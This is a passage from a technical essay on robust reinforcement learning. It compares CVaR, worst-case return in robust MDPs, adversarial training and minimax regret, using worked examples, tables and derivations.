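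Defenders of the distributional approach reply that CVaR keeps its guarantee for every distribution under the cap, including the true one if the original guess was not too far off. They also reply that data can correct the reference distribution. Rajeswaran and colleagues started EPOpt with a distribution far from the target robot's true mass and friction, updated it by Bayes' rule after every episode on the target (itself a simulation), and retrained. They had a good policy after 11 episodes, whereas learning from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000. Both replies hold only if the initial distribution gives the truth some probability. In EPOpt, sampling from the initial distribution worked well unless that distribution gave the true parameters very low probability, in which case the method needed a different way of sampling.

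A related complaint is that $\alpha$ and $\rho$ are arbitrary. The hopping-robot problem gives no reason to protect the worst 10% rather than the worst 5%. The dual form at least gives $\alpha$ a meaning that designers can debate, since choosing 20% means assuming that no environment will turn out to be more than five times as common as expected. A designer with data can set the radius statistically. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the basic recipe, which is to make the set just large enough to contain the true distribution with a chosen level of confidence. But *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (2023) warns that a ball of that size may also contain many irrelevant distributions, and the policy then gives up performance to guard against them. The recipe also requires a measured sample of real environments.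 For a maze generator there is often no real population to sample, so the designer is left to train with several values and compare the results, as Rajeswaran and colleagues did.

Unsolvable environments cause a more mechanical problem. Suppose a share $u$ of randomly generated mazes has no path to the goal, so that every policy earns 0 there, and no policy earns less than 0 anywhere. If $\alpha$ is at most $u$, the whole tail can consist of unsolvable mazes, and CVaR is 0 for every policy. If $\alpha$ is larger, then

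$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \frac{\alpha - u}{\alpha}\;\mathrm{CVaR}^{\text{solvable}}_{\alpha'}(\pi), \qquad \alpha' = \frac{\alpha - u}{1 - u}.$$

Policies rank as they would on the solvable mazes alone, but at a smaller $\alpha'$ than the designer asked for. With 8% unsolvable mazes and $\alpha$ = 10%, training in effect targets the worst 2.2% of solvable mazes. EPOpt would keep 24 episodes from a batch of 240, and about 19 of them would come from unsolvable mazes, where there is nothing to learn. Domain randomisation would use all 240 episodes, so it would waste only about 8% of those it trains on.

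The obvious remedy is to remove such environments. A path-finding program can check whether a maze is solvable, and Rutherford and colleagues include only solvable levels when they use CVaR to test trained agents. Where no such check exists, a larger $\alpha$ reduces the influence of unsolvable environments but does not eliminate it. For example, a hopping robot may be too heavy for its motors to lift, so a low return could result from either a poor policy or the robot's weight. Telling these apart requires an estimate of the best return achievable with that robot, which regret takes into account.

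## The case for worst-case return: robust decision processes and adversarial training

CVaR and ambiguity sets turn into worst-case return when the designer makes them cautious enough. Optimizing worst-case return directly requires no reference distribution, only the set of environments that could occur. In the table of four policies, B earns at least 10 in every environment, so its average and its CVaR at every $\alpha$ are at least 10 whatever the true probabilities are. A's average would fall from 83 to 0 if every robot ended up in θ3.

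A guaranteed minimum matters most when a limit has to hold in every environment. If a robot arm must not press on a person too hard, the limit applies to every payload the arm might carry, and a low average force does not make up for exceeding it with one payload. Probabilities are also of little use against a hostile opponent, who can study the finished policy and pick the environment where it fails. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block the car, and hesitation may prompt others to speed up and close the gap. No fixed distribution over traffic describes this, because the traffic depends on how the car drives.

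Ganguly and colleagues combine the hostile opponent with a safety limit. If $\pi$ is the car's policy and $\bar\pi$ the other drivers', the problem is

$$\max_\pi \min_{\bar\pi} J_r(\pi, \bar\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_{\bar\pi} J_u(\pi, \bar\pi) \ge b,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return, $J_u$ is the expected total of a safety score and $b$ is the lowest acceptable total. The drivers who cost the car the most time need not be the ones who put it in the most danger, so the two minima can involve different opponents. This rules out the usual shortcut of adding a weighted safety score to the reward and solving for a single opponent. They instead subtract a heavy penalty whenever safety falls below $b$, and nothing otherwise.

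Most environments are not adversarial. Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the wind does not respond to a drone's control policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too cautious. How much this caution reduces performance depends on what the imagined opponent is allowed to do.

### The robust Bellman equation

A robust Markov decision process (MDP) replaces the single known transition function of an ordinary MDP with a set of possible ones. The theory arose because planners estimate transition probabilities from data, and small errors in the estimates can badly damage the performance of a policy that looks optimal. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) both address this problem by planning for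 the worst probabilities in a set around the estimate.

Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of possible next-state distributions after action $a$ in state $s$. Let $V_n(s)$ be the largest expected total reward that a policy can guarantee from step $n$ to the end, starting in $s$. At the final step this is just the final reward. For an earlier step, Iyengar splits the opponent's choice into the distribution $p$ for the current step and the transition probabilities $\bar P$ for all later steps. If the opponent can combine any $p$ with any $\bar P$, then for a fixed policy

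$$\min_{p,\,\bar P}\, \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[r_n + \mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\left[r_{n+1} + r_{n+2} + \dots\right]\right] = \min_{p}\, \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[r_n + \min_{\bar P}\, \mathbb{E}_{\bar P}\left[r_{n+1} + r_{n+2} + \dots\right]\right].$$

The inner minimum is the total that the policy guarantees from the next state onwards. Since the agent can choose its later actions separately for each state it might reach, the best policy guarantees $V_{n+1}(s')$ from each next state $s'$. This gives the robust Bellman equation:

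$$V_n(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + V_{n+1}(s')\right].$$

The ordinary Bellman equation is the same without the minimum. A planner solves either one backwards from the last step. When there is no last step and later rewards are discounted by $\gamma$, the equation becomes

$$V(s) = \max_a \left\{R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s')\right\}.$$

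Each application of the right-hand side to a guess for $V$ multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the solution from any starting guess.

The inner minimum is often easy to compute. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 6 and 0 with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for an expected value of 6.8. If the true distribution can differ from this estimate by a total variation distance of up to 0.1, the worst one moves 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst, and the expected value drops to 5.8. Iyengar shows that for several uncertainty sets built from statistical confidence regions, robust planning takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning. Nilim and El Ghaoui bounded the error with Kullback–Leibler divergence and found that the robust recursion has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

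### Rectangularity

The derivation assumes that the opponent can combine any current distribution with any later ones. Iyengar calls this assumption rectangularity and argues that the recursion gives the true guaranteed reward only if the assumption holds. He criticises an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui for stating a similar recursion without proving that any policy achieves its value.

In his version, known as $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the opponent chooses separately for every state and action. In a weaker version, $s$-rectangularity, the opponent still chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state can be linked. The agent may then need to randomise. Suppose a room has two doors and the opponent must jam exactly one, knowing the agent's policy but not the result of any coin flip. An agent that always tries the same door never gets through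 in the worst case, while one that picks a door by flipping a coin gets through half the time. Under $(s,a)$-rectangularity, the opponent could jam both doors.

A family of environments with one shared parameter is usually not rectangular in either sense. Consider a robot on a floor with unknown grip $\theta$, between 0.1 and 0.9. It makes a choice in two states. At a crate, it can push, which works with probability $1-\theta$ because crates slide more easily on slippery floors. At a ramp, it can climb, which works with probability $\theta$. Each success earns 10 and each failure earns 0, and the robot moves on in either case. In both states it can take a detour instead, for a certain reward of 4. The expected returns are:

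| Plan | θ = 0.1 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.9 | Worst case in the family | Rectangular worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, then climb | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Push, then detour | 13 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Detour, then climb | 5 | 9 | 13 | 5 | 5 |
| Detour twice | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Pushing and climbing earns 10 on every floor, because more grip lowers the value of the push and raises the value of the climb by the same amount. No policy can guarantee more, because at $\theta = 0.5$ even a robot that knew the grip could earn only 10. The robust Bellman equation gives a different policy because it lets the opponent choose the grip separately at each obstacle. At the ramp, the opponent sets the grip to 0.1, so climbing is worth 1 and the detour is worth 4. At the crate, the opponent sets it to 0.9, so pushing is also worth 1. The robot therefore takes both detours and earns 8, to guard against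 a floor that is sticky under the crate and slippery on the ramp, even though the family contains no such floor.

The rectangular guarantee is still valid, since the opponent can match any single shared $\theta$ and has other options too. In this example, the guarantee is lower than necessary by 2 points for the best plan and by 8 for the plan of pushing and climbing.

Rectangularity also removes the value of memory. Iyengar proves that the best policy in his finite-horizon model depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken. A robot whose foot slips learns nothing about the next step, because the opponent may choose a different grip there. Iyengar warns that such an opponent is not always appropriate, especially over an infinite horizon. He also shows that the effects are not serious if the designer allows only stationary policies, which act the same way on every visit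 to a state. That result concerns changes over time, so it does not help the robot at the crate and the ramp, where the same parameter links two different states.

### Families that share parameters

Shared parameters are common, and *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two examples. Statistical confidence regions often limit the total error across all transition probabilities, so a larger error in one state leaves less room for error elsewhere. In medicine, a patient's genetic background may affect the course of a disease at every stage, which links all the transitions to a few hidden factors.

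For such sets the problem is much harder. Abate and colleagues cite a 2013 proof by Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem that finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, even convex ones, as is computing the worst-case return of a single given policy. Small families can still be tractable. With one friction parameter, a designer can run a policy at many values of $\theta$ and take the lowest return. When many parameters vary together under joint constraints, the designer must accept either an approximate solution or the extra caution of a rectangular set.

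Wang and Si found a case where rectangularity is unnecessary. Their agent acts forever and cares about its average reward per step. It can remember everything, and the opponent must pick one transition function at the start and keep it, just as $\theta$ stays fixed in an environment family. Let $\alpha_p$ be the best average reward that an agent could earn if it knew that the transition function was $p$. No policy can guarantee more than the smallest $\alpha_p$ in the set, because the opponent can always choose that $p$. An agent that learns as it goes can reach this limit. If its cumulative learning loss grows more slowly than the number of steps, whatever $p$ is, the loss per step shrinks to zero. The agent's average reward then approaches $\alpha_p$ in every environment, including the worst one. (Wang and Si call the cumulative loss "regret", in the online-learning sense.)

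In the crate-and-ramp example, suppose the robot repeats the two tasks forever on the same floor. A learning robot would eventually earn 13 per round at grips of 0.1 and 0.9, and 10 at 0.5. Its worst-case return is 10, the same as for always pushing and climbing, but it earns more on extreme floors. In the long run it has no shortfall on any floor, so worst-case return and minimax regret no longer conflict.

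The result requires that early mistakes can be undone. Wang and Si assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it leaves for good under every policy, and they construct a problem without this property in which every policy keeps losing reward at a constant rate. Their criterion also leaves out the reward lost while learning, which a robot with only a few episodes cannot ignore. They measure this loss by the total reward gained or lost relative to the guaranteed average. For typical learning algorithms, this total can fall without limit, roughly with the square root of the number of steps. Their own policy starts with the best policy for the worst-case model, statistically tests whether the observed transitions fit that model, and switches to a learning algorithm if they do not. It repeats this in stages of increasing length and makes false alarms rarer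 each time, which keeps the total loss below a fixed bound at every horizon.

### Training against an adversary

The robust Bellman equation needs a value for every state, which is impractical for a robot with continuous joint angles. Adversarial training replaces the exact minimum with a second neural network, the adversary, and trains the two networks against each other. Dennis and colleagues cite 2017 work by Pinto and colleagues as an example in robotics.

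The designer first decides what the adversary controls. The adversary can set $\theta$ once at the start of an episode, or it can apply a disturbance at every step, such as a force on the robot's body. The program then runs a batch of episodes with both networks. The agent's reward is the return $U_\theta(\pi)$, and the adversary's is $-U_\theta(\pi)$. In the common alternating scheme, the program alternates between improving the agent for several rounds with the adversary frozen and improving the adversary with the agent frozen. Each network uses an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, because the other network is part of its environment.

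In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the adversary sees the whole grid and builds the maze one object at a time, placing the agent, then the goal, then the obstacles. It has far more choices than an adversary that sets a single friction value, and it learns which combinations of placements lower the agent's return.

A neural adversary finds an environment that is bad for the current policy, but there may be a worse one. The lowest return it finds is therefore an upper bound on the true worst case, whereas the safety guarantee that motivates the objective requires a lower bound. The agent may also learn to resist one particular adversary and forget how to handle earlier ones.

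Training against a population of adversaries is meant to reduce this problem. In each episode the agent faces one adversary drawn at random, so it has to cope with several kinds of disturbance. This also changes the objective to the agent's average return over the population. In maze experiments, Dennis and colleagues drew both the agent and the adversary from populations and found no clear benefit. The longest mazes these agents learned to solve were about as long as those solved by agents trained with a single adversary or with domain randomisation.

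Max-min actor-critic methods let the adversary search more directly. An actor-critic algorithm trains a policy (the actor) together with a network that predicts returns (the critic). If the critic also takes $\theta$ as an input, the adversary can use the critic's gradient to adjust $\theta$ and lower the predicted return, without running new episodes for every candidate. The actor then improves its actions at the resulting $\theta$. The search depends on the accuracy of the critic's predictions, and it can stop at a value of $\theta$ that is worse than nearby values but not the worst in the family.

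Some newer methods come with convergence proofs. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda, 2026) uses a double loop. The inner loop takes repeated gradient steps towards the worst dynamics for the current policy, and then the outer loop updates the policy. This keeps each policy update close to the true worst case but requires more computation per update. The convergence proof assumes smooth dynamics and a limit on how much the transition probabilities change between the adversary's updates.

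Ganguly and colleagues address uncertainty about the dynamics themselves. Their algorithm learns a model from past episodes and tracks how uncertain its predictions are. Before each episode, it chooses the agent's policy under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data and the opponent's policy under the least favourable ones. Optimism encourages the agent to explore, and the pessimistic opponent exposes weaknesses. Ganguly and colleagues prove that, averaged over episodes, both the shortfall from the best worst-case performance and the safety violations shrink to zero.

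### Unsolvable environments

If the family contains an environment in which every policy fails, the adversary can minimize the agent's return by always choosing that environment. In a maze, it can wall off the goal, which leaves the agent with nothing to learn. Training can then stall even when the agent has learned almost nothing about solvable mazes.

Dennis and colleagues showed a similar collapse with a simulated hopping robot of the kind used to test EPOpt. The adversary applied an extra torque to each of the robot's joints at every step. The limit on this torque rose from 0.1 to 1.0 times the agent's own strength over 300 iterations, and training then continued at full strength. Against an adversary trained to minimise return, the agent's reward fell to zero and stayed there. They also tested the policies without an adversary on robots with different masses and friction coefficients.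 The policy from worst-case training did poorly, while PAIRED produced a more robust one.

This collapse is expected under a worst-case objective. An adversary as strong as the robot can cancel the torque in every joint, so the best achievable worst-case return is close to zero and almost any policy attains it. The experiment is good evidence that a badly chosen limit on the adversary can ruin worst-case training, but weaker evidence against worst-case training with a sensible limit, because it deliberately removed the limit.

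The problem can also affect the choice of policy when training works perfectly. Dennis and colleagues give an example with two policies and two environments. One policy earns 0 in both environments, and the other earns 100 in the first and $-1$ in the second, where no policy can succeed. Maximizing worst-case return selects the policy that always earns 0, because it avoids the loss of 1. Minimax regret selects the other policy, because an unwinnable environment contributes little or no regret.

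Defenders of worst-case return reply that the designer should not include such environments. An uncertainty set should contain the conditions that could plausibly occur. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem use observed transitions to choose its size, as designers can for ambiguity sets, and find the policy with the best worst-case return over it. The guarantee then holds at the chosen confidence level, without the designer assigning probabilities to the environments.

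Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, limit how much a small set can cost. They allow each next-state distribution to differ from its estimate by a total variation distance of up to $\sigma$, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. They prove that the best guaranteed average reward is at most $\sigma H_0$ below the best average reward under the estimated model. Here $H_0$ measures how much more total reward the agent collects from the best starting state than from the worst one. If $\sigma = 0.01$ and $H_0 = 10$, guarding against the worst case lowers the best achievable average by at most 0.1 per step. If the designer can tolerate an error larger than about $\sigma H_0$, then solving the ordinary problem is already robust enough. A more accurate robust policy may need many more samples. (These results assume a rectangular set and that every policy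 eventually settles into a single recurring group of states.)

This reply works better for physical parameters than for mazes. A limit on the adversary's torque excludes impossible tasks while leaving useful variation. But a new wall changes a move from certain to impossible, which is a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible. Limiting the number of walls doesn't help much either, because four blocks can seal off a goal in an open grid if the agent cannot move diagonally. The designer would have to filter out unsolvable mazes one by one, as with CVaR.

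### Choosing among equally robust policies

Even without an adversary network, many policies can tie for the best worst-case return if there is one environment in which no policy can do well. Abate and colleagues propose breaking such ties by choosing a policy that has the highest worst-case return and is also "best-effort", meaning that no other policy does at least as well under every possible transition function and better under at least one. This prevents the violation of strong dominance that Wald's rule allows.

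Their example has two states. The agent earns 1 per step in the second state and nothing in the first. From the first state, one action leads to the second with probability $\xi$ and another with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ lies between 0 and 0.5. At $\xi = 0$ the agent can never leave the first state, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0, and worst-case planning gives no reason to prefer either action. But the second action is better at every other value of $\xi$. With a discount factor of 0.9, always choosing it gives a return of 6.2 at $\xi = 0.5$, compared with 4.5 for the first action.

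Abate and colleagues prove that a policy with both properties always exists when the uncertainty set is $s$-rectangular, and they give an algorithm for finding one. It first computes all policies with the highest worst-case return. If there are several, it keeps those with the highest return under the most favourable transition function. If these also tie, it compares how quickly their returns rise as the transition probabilities move away from the worst case, and then makes a similar comparison near the best case.

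They tested this on a slippery grid, where the agent minimises the number of steps to a goal. Each direction has two actions. One slips with a fixed probability $p$, and the other with an unknown probability between a lower value $q$ and $p$. Both actions have the same worst case, but only the second is best-effort. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, mostly chose whichever action came first in the file. On a grid with 10,000 states, it chose the best-effort action in 21% of states when that action came second and in 85% when it came first. Adding the best-case step raised the share to 100% in every test. On the same grid, with the best-effort action second, it increased the running time from 48.9 to 54.4 seconds. On smaller grids the time roughly doubled, to about 4 seconds.

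The fix takes little computation, but it breaks only exact ties, so it would reject a policy that is slightly worse in the worst case and much better everywhere else. Abate and colleagues name near-ties as a topic for future work. The fix can also make an odd choice for a designer who wanted caution. Suppose we add an environment in which every policy earns 0 to the family in the table of four policies. All four policies then tie in the worst case, and none dominates another, so all four are best-effort. The best-case step would choose A, because its highest return, 100, is the largest.

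### Adding a constant to one environment

Worst-case return compares raw returns across environments, so it depends on how high the returns are in each one, including any part that the agent cannot influence. This is why it violates bonus invariance. Adding 50 to every return in θ3 gives:

| Policy | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 60 |
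| B | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| C | 75 | 60 | 54 | 54 | 25 |
| D | 40 | 80 | 52 | 40 | 60 |

Any bonus above 26 switches the worst-case choice from B to C, because C's lowest return then exceeds 30, the most B can guarantee. Every return in θ3 rises by 50, taking the best from 10 to 60, so the shortfalls there are still 10, 0, 6 and 8.

Critics object that worst-case return depends on parts of the reward that the agent can't affect. Suppose a company subtracts each warehouse's rent from its robot's reward. The rent is the same whatever the robot does, but if it is high enough in one warehouse, that warehouse becomes the worst case for every policy. An adversary would then keep sending the robot there, even if it already works almost perfectly in that warehouse and badly in the others.

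For some rewards, though, the designer cares about the absolute level of return. If the return is the charge left in a drone's battery, an extra 50 units in θ3 makes that environment safer, and the designer is right to worry more about θ1 and θ2, where B finishes with only 30. Minimax regret would ignore the extra charge, and it would treat a loss of 10 units the same way whether the drone had 60 left or was about to crash.

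## The case for minimax regret

In the table of four policies, θ3 alone determines which policy has the best worst-case return. It has much less influence under minimax regret. Returns in θ3 range from 0 to 10, so no policy's regret there can exceed 10, while regrets reach 70 in θ1 and 60 in θ2. If a maze's goal is walled off or a hopping robot is too heavy for its motors, all policies earn nearly the same return and have regret close to zero, so the designer doesn't have to find and remove such environments.

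In any environment where some policy does well, a policy with low maximum regret does nearly as well. Policy C has a maximum regret of 25, so even a policy built for a single environment can't beat it by more than 25 there. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, count this guarantee as an advantage over averaging, because it holds whatever the probabilities are. Maximum regret also gives the designer a stopping point, because a policy with a maximum regret of 0 is the best policy in every environment. A worst-case return of 10 doesn't show whether a better policy exists, since 10 may be the most that any policy could earn or a small fraction of it.

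Adding a constant to every return in one environment leaves regret unchanged, but rescaling the returns changes it. If the designer multiplies all returns in θ3 by 12, C's regret there rises from 6 to 72, and B becomes the minimax regret choice with a maximum regret of 70. The designer therefore still has to make sure that a point of return is worth the same in every environment.

### Success wherever success is possible

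Dennis and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a clear distinction between success and failure, minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds in every environment where success is possible, if such a policy exists. They assume that every achievable return is either a success, between $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, or a failure, between $F_{\min}$ and $F_{\max}$, and that the gap between these two ranges is wider than either range.

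Suppose that successes return 0.9 to 1.0 and failures return 0 to 0.1. Take a policy that succeeds wherever possible. In a solvable environment it returns at least 0.9, and the best achievable return is at most 1.0, so its regret is at most 0.1. In an unsolvable environment, all returns lie between 0 and 0.1, so its regret is again at most 0.1. Now take a policy that fails in just one solvable environment. It returns at most 0.1 there, while some other policy returns at least 0.9, so its regret is at least 0.8. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest maximum, and that maximum is at most 0.1, because the reliable policy achieves it. A policy with an avoidable failure is therefore never selected. In general, the argument needs only

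$$\max\left(S_{\max}-S_{\min},\; F_{\max}-F_{\min}\right) \;<\; S_{\min}-F_{\max}.$$

The left side is the most regret a reliable policy can have, and the right side is the least regret an avoidable failure can cause.

Many ordinary reward functions violate this inequality. In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, an agent that reaches the goal at step $M$ of a possible $T$ earns $1 - 0.9M/T$, and an agent that never reaches it earns 0. Returns for successful runs can differ by almost 0.9, but the slowest success earns only 0.1 more than failure. With a limit of 250 steps and no discounting, wandering for 100 extra steps in an easy maze gives a regret of 0.36, while failing in a maze whose shortest route takes 200 steps gives a regret of only 0.28. Minimax regret could then favour a policy that gives up on the long maze over one that solves both mazes slowly. A designer who wants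 the theorem to apply could give a reward of 0.9 for reaching the goal and at most 0.1 more for speed.

The theorem's most demanding assumption is that one policy can succeed everywhere. Suppose two mazes look the same from the start, but the goal is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, and there is only time to try one door. A policy that always picks the same door fails in one of the mazes, with a regret of at least 0.8. Failing in a third, easy maze may then leave its maximum regret unchanged, so minimax regret no longer rules out that failure. With enough time to look behind both doors, a policy with memory could succeed in all three mazes, and the theorem would apply again.

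### Why no fixed distribution gives the same result

Maximizing average return can reject a policy that succeeds in every environment. Dennis and colleagues construct a family of five environments in which returns of 75 to 100 count as successes. A cautious policy earns 75 in all five. Five specialist policies each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the fifth, and each fails in a different one. Each specialist averages 80 across the five environments, so a uniform average favors the specialists. The cautious policy's maximum regret is 25 and each specialist's is 100, so minimax regret selects the cautious policy.

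Under a uniform distribution, every specialist averages 80, more than the cautious policy's 75. Under any other distribution, the five specialists' averages still have a mean of 80, because in every environment four of them earn 100 and one earns 0. At least one specialist therefore averages 80 or more, so no fixed $P$ makes domain randomisation prefer the cautious policy.

A defender of averaging can again reply that the reward should penalize failure more. If failure returned less than −25, the cautious policy would have the highest average under the uniform distribution. The theorem is more useful to a designer who knows that failure is much worse than a slow success but cannot say how much worse.

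The example also shows that the theorem does not cover random mixtures of policies. Suppose the agent picks one of the five specialists at random before each episode. It then has an expected return of 80 in every environment and a maximum regret of 20, lower than the cautious policy's 25. Minimax regret would select this mixture, although it fails in one episode out of five. The theorem assumes that every return is clearly a success or clearly a failure, but a random choice can produce any average in between. This limit matters in practice because most deep reinforcement-learning algorithms train policies that choose actions partly at random.

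### Working out the equilibrium

In the table of four policies, the equilibrium mixture of A and C lowers the maximum regret from 25 to about 23.1. To derive it, let the agent play A with probability $p$ and C otherwise. A has regrets of 0 in θ1 and 60 in θ2, and C has regrets of 25 and 20, so the expected regrets are

$$\text{θ1: } 25(1-p), \qquad \text{θ2: } 60p + 20(1-p) = 20 + 40p.$$

Raising $p$ lowers the first and raises the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal, at $p = 1/13$. Both are then $300/13$, or about 23.1, while regret in θ3 is only about 6.3.

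The adversary's side shows that no other mixture does better. Let the adversary play θ1 with probability $q$ and θ2 otherwise. A then has an average regret of $60(1-q)$, and C has one of $20 + 5q$. These are equal at $q = 8/13$, where both are again $300/13$. The other two policies do worse against this adversary:

| Policy | Average return on the adversary's mixture | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
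| A | 69.2 | 23.1 |
| B | 30.0 | 62.3 |
| C | 69.2 | 23.1 |
| D | 55.4 | 36.9 |

Every policy and every mixture of policies has an average regret of at least 23.1 on this distribution. Maximum regret cannot be lower than average regret, so 23.1 is the smallest achievable maximum.

In each row, the return and the regret add up to 92.3, the average of the best achievable returns (100 with probability 8/13 and 80 with probability 5/13). The agent cannot change this total, so maximising average return on the adversary's mixture is the same as minimising average regret on it. The same holds for any fixed distribution. The agent can therefore learn from ordinary rewards with an ordinary algorithm, and only the adversary needs the best achievable returns. The agent's task resembles domain randomisation, except that the adversary changes the distribution when the agent's policy changes.

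The gain from randomising is small here, and only on average. The agent runs policy A in one episode in 13, and if the environment is θ2, it earns 20 in that episode instead of the 60 it would have earned with C. The mixture also works only if the environment does not depend on the agent's random draw. A designer who has to explain a robot's behaviour to a regulator may reasonably prefer C on its own.

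### An unused option can change the choice

The violation of Milnor's row adjunction axiom is the classical objection to minimax regret, and the statistician Herman Chernoff raised it in the 1950s. Suppose someone adds a policy E that earns 140 in θ1 and nothing elsewhere. The best return in θ1 rises from 100 to 140, and every other policy's regret there rises by 40:

| Policy | θ1 | θ2 | θ3 | Largest regret |
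|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| B | 110 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| C | 65 | 20 | 6 | 65 |
| D | 100 | 0 | 8 | 100 |
| E | 0 | 80 | 10 | 80 |

Adding E moves the choice from C to A, even though A and C have not changed and the designer does not use E. Critics find this switch irrational. Regan and Boutilier note that Savage suggested the minimax regret criterion without endorsing it.

Defenders reply that E is relevant even if nobody uses it, because it shows what was possible. Before E appeared, a designer who chose C believed it gave up at most 25 points in θ1, but it turns out to give up 65. If the aim is to limit how much the agent gives up, this is a good reason to reconsider. Defenders can add that reinforcement learning seldom starts from a short list of options. The designer fixes a class of policies in advance, such as everything a given neural network can represent, rather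 than adding options one at a time. Regret then compares each policy with the best in that class.

Randomising weakens this example because the best mixture does use E, with probability 0.36, and C with probability 0.64, for a maximum regret of 41.6. But the objection still applies in other cases. If E also lost 1,000 points in θ2, the agent would never play it, but having it available would still raise the probability of A from 1/13 to 9/13.

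The defenders' reply is convincing when the return of 140 is a real achievement, but weaker when E exploits a bug in the simulator, for example by making the robot vibrate across the floor. No designer would deploy E, but its score would still make C look worse than A. The designer therefore has to restrict the comparison to acceptable policies, and the choice between A and C then depends on which policies count as acceptable. Average return and worst-case return avoid this problem because they score each policy independently of the others.

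### Planning when only the rewards are uncertain

In small families, a program can compute regret exactly and search for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Regan and Boutilier do this for families whose members share transitions and differ only in their rewards. They study this case because people find it hard to state their preferences as exact numbers. A user might say only that a reward lies between 2 and 8, so the planner has to find a policy that is good for every reward function within those limits.

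The method describes a policy by its discounted visits. Let $f(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is then $r \cdot f$, the sum of each reward times the matching number of visits. The minimax regret problem becomes

$$\min_f \; \max_{r,\,g}\; \left(r\cdot g - r\cdot f\right),$$

where an adversary chooses both the reward function $r$ and a rival policy $g$ that does well under it.

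Since there are infinitely many reward functions, the program starts with a short list of pairs $(r, g)$ and finds the $f$ with the lowest maximum regret over that list. It then searches the whole set for the pair that gives $f$ the most regret. If that regret exceeds the maximum over the list, the program adds the pair and repeats. Otherwise, $f$ is optimal. The same loop solves the table of four policies in two rounds. With only θ1 on the list, the agent plays A and appears to have no regret. A search over all three environments finds a regret of 60 in θ2, so the program adds θ2 and the agent switches to the mixture of A and C, with a regret of 23.1. A second search finds no higher regret, so the loop stops without adding θ3.

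The search for the worst pair takes the most computation because it involves a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. Regan and Boutilier found the exact method feasible only for small problems and tested it on random ones with ten states and five actions. Their faster version lets those variables take fractional values. The search may then miss the worst reward function, so the computed minimax regret can be too low but never too high. The average error was well under 10%, but even a small underestimate matters to a designer who wants a guarantee.

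These experiments also give an unusual argument for regret: it helps a designer decide what to find out. The program asked a simulated user yes-or-no questions about individual rewards and used the current minimax regret solution to help choose them. On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it reached a maximum regret of zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards remained, but it no longer affected which policy was best. In a server-allocation problem with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret-based method asked about 12% of them, while a method based on worst-case return asked about 68% and ended with worse policies. After the first few questions, the regret-based method was ahead even on worst-case return.

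### Planning when the transitions are uncertain too

Friction and wall positions change the transitions, which makes planning harder. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) group a 2009 paper by Xu and Mannor with Regan and Boutilier's work as methods for uncertain costs only. They credit Xu and Mannor with pointing out that the best policy may have to randomise. For uncertain transitions, they build on papers from 2013 and 2017 by Ahmed and colleagues, who represent the family by a finite sample of complete environments. Friction is the same in every state of a sampled environment, so this approach avoids the excess caution of rectangular sets.

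Ahmed and colleagues wrote the search for the best deterministic, memoryless policy as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving it is exact for the sampled environments but slow, so they also proposed two approximations. One makes small changes to a policy until none improves it. This may miss the best policy and works only for tasks with a fixed number of steps. The other, cumulative expected myopic regret (CEMR), compares the policy with the action that has the highest immediate reward in each state, instead of with the best overall plan.

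The myopic comparison in CEMR can lead to a much worse choice. Suppose one road costs 1 now but leads to a bridge with a toll of 10, and another road costs 2 and has no toll. The first road's true regret is 9, but its CEMR is 0, because it has the lowest immediate cost and the driver has no alternative at the bridge. The second road's CEMR is 1, so minimising CEMR selects the first.

Rigter and colleagues replace this with a recursion that measures regret correctly in any single environment. Let $V^\star(s)$ be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$, $c(s,a)$ the cost of action $a$, and $T$ the transition probabilities. Each action has a gap

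$$G(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^\star(s') - V^\star(s),$$

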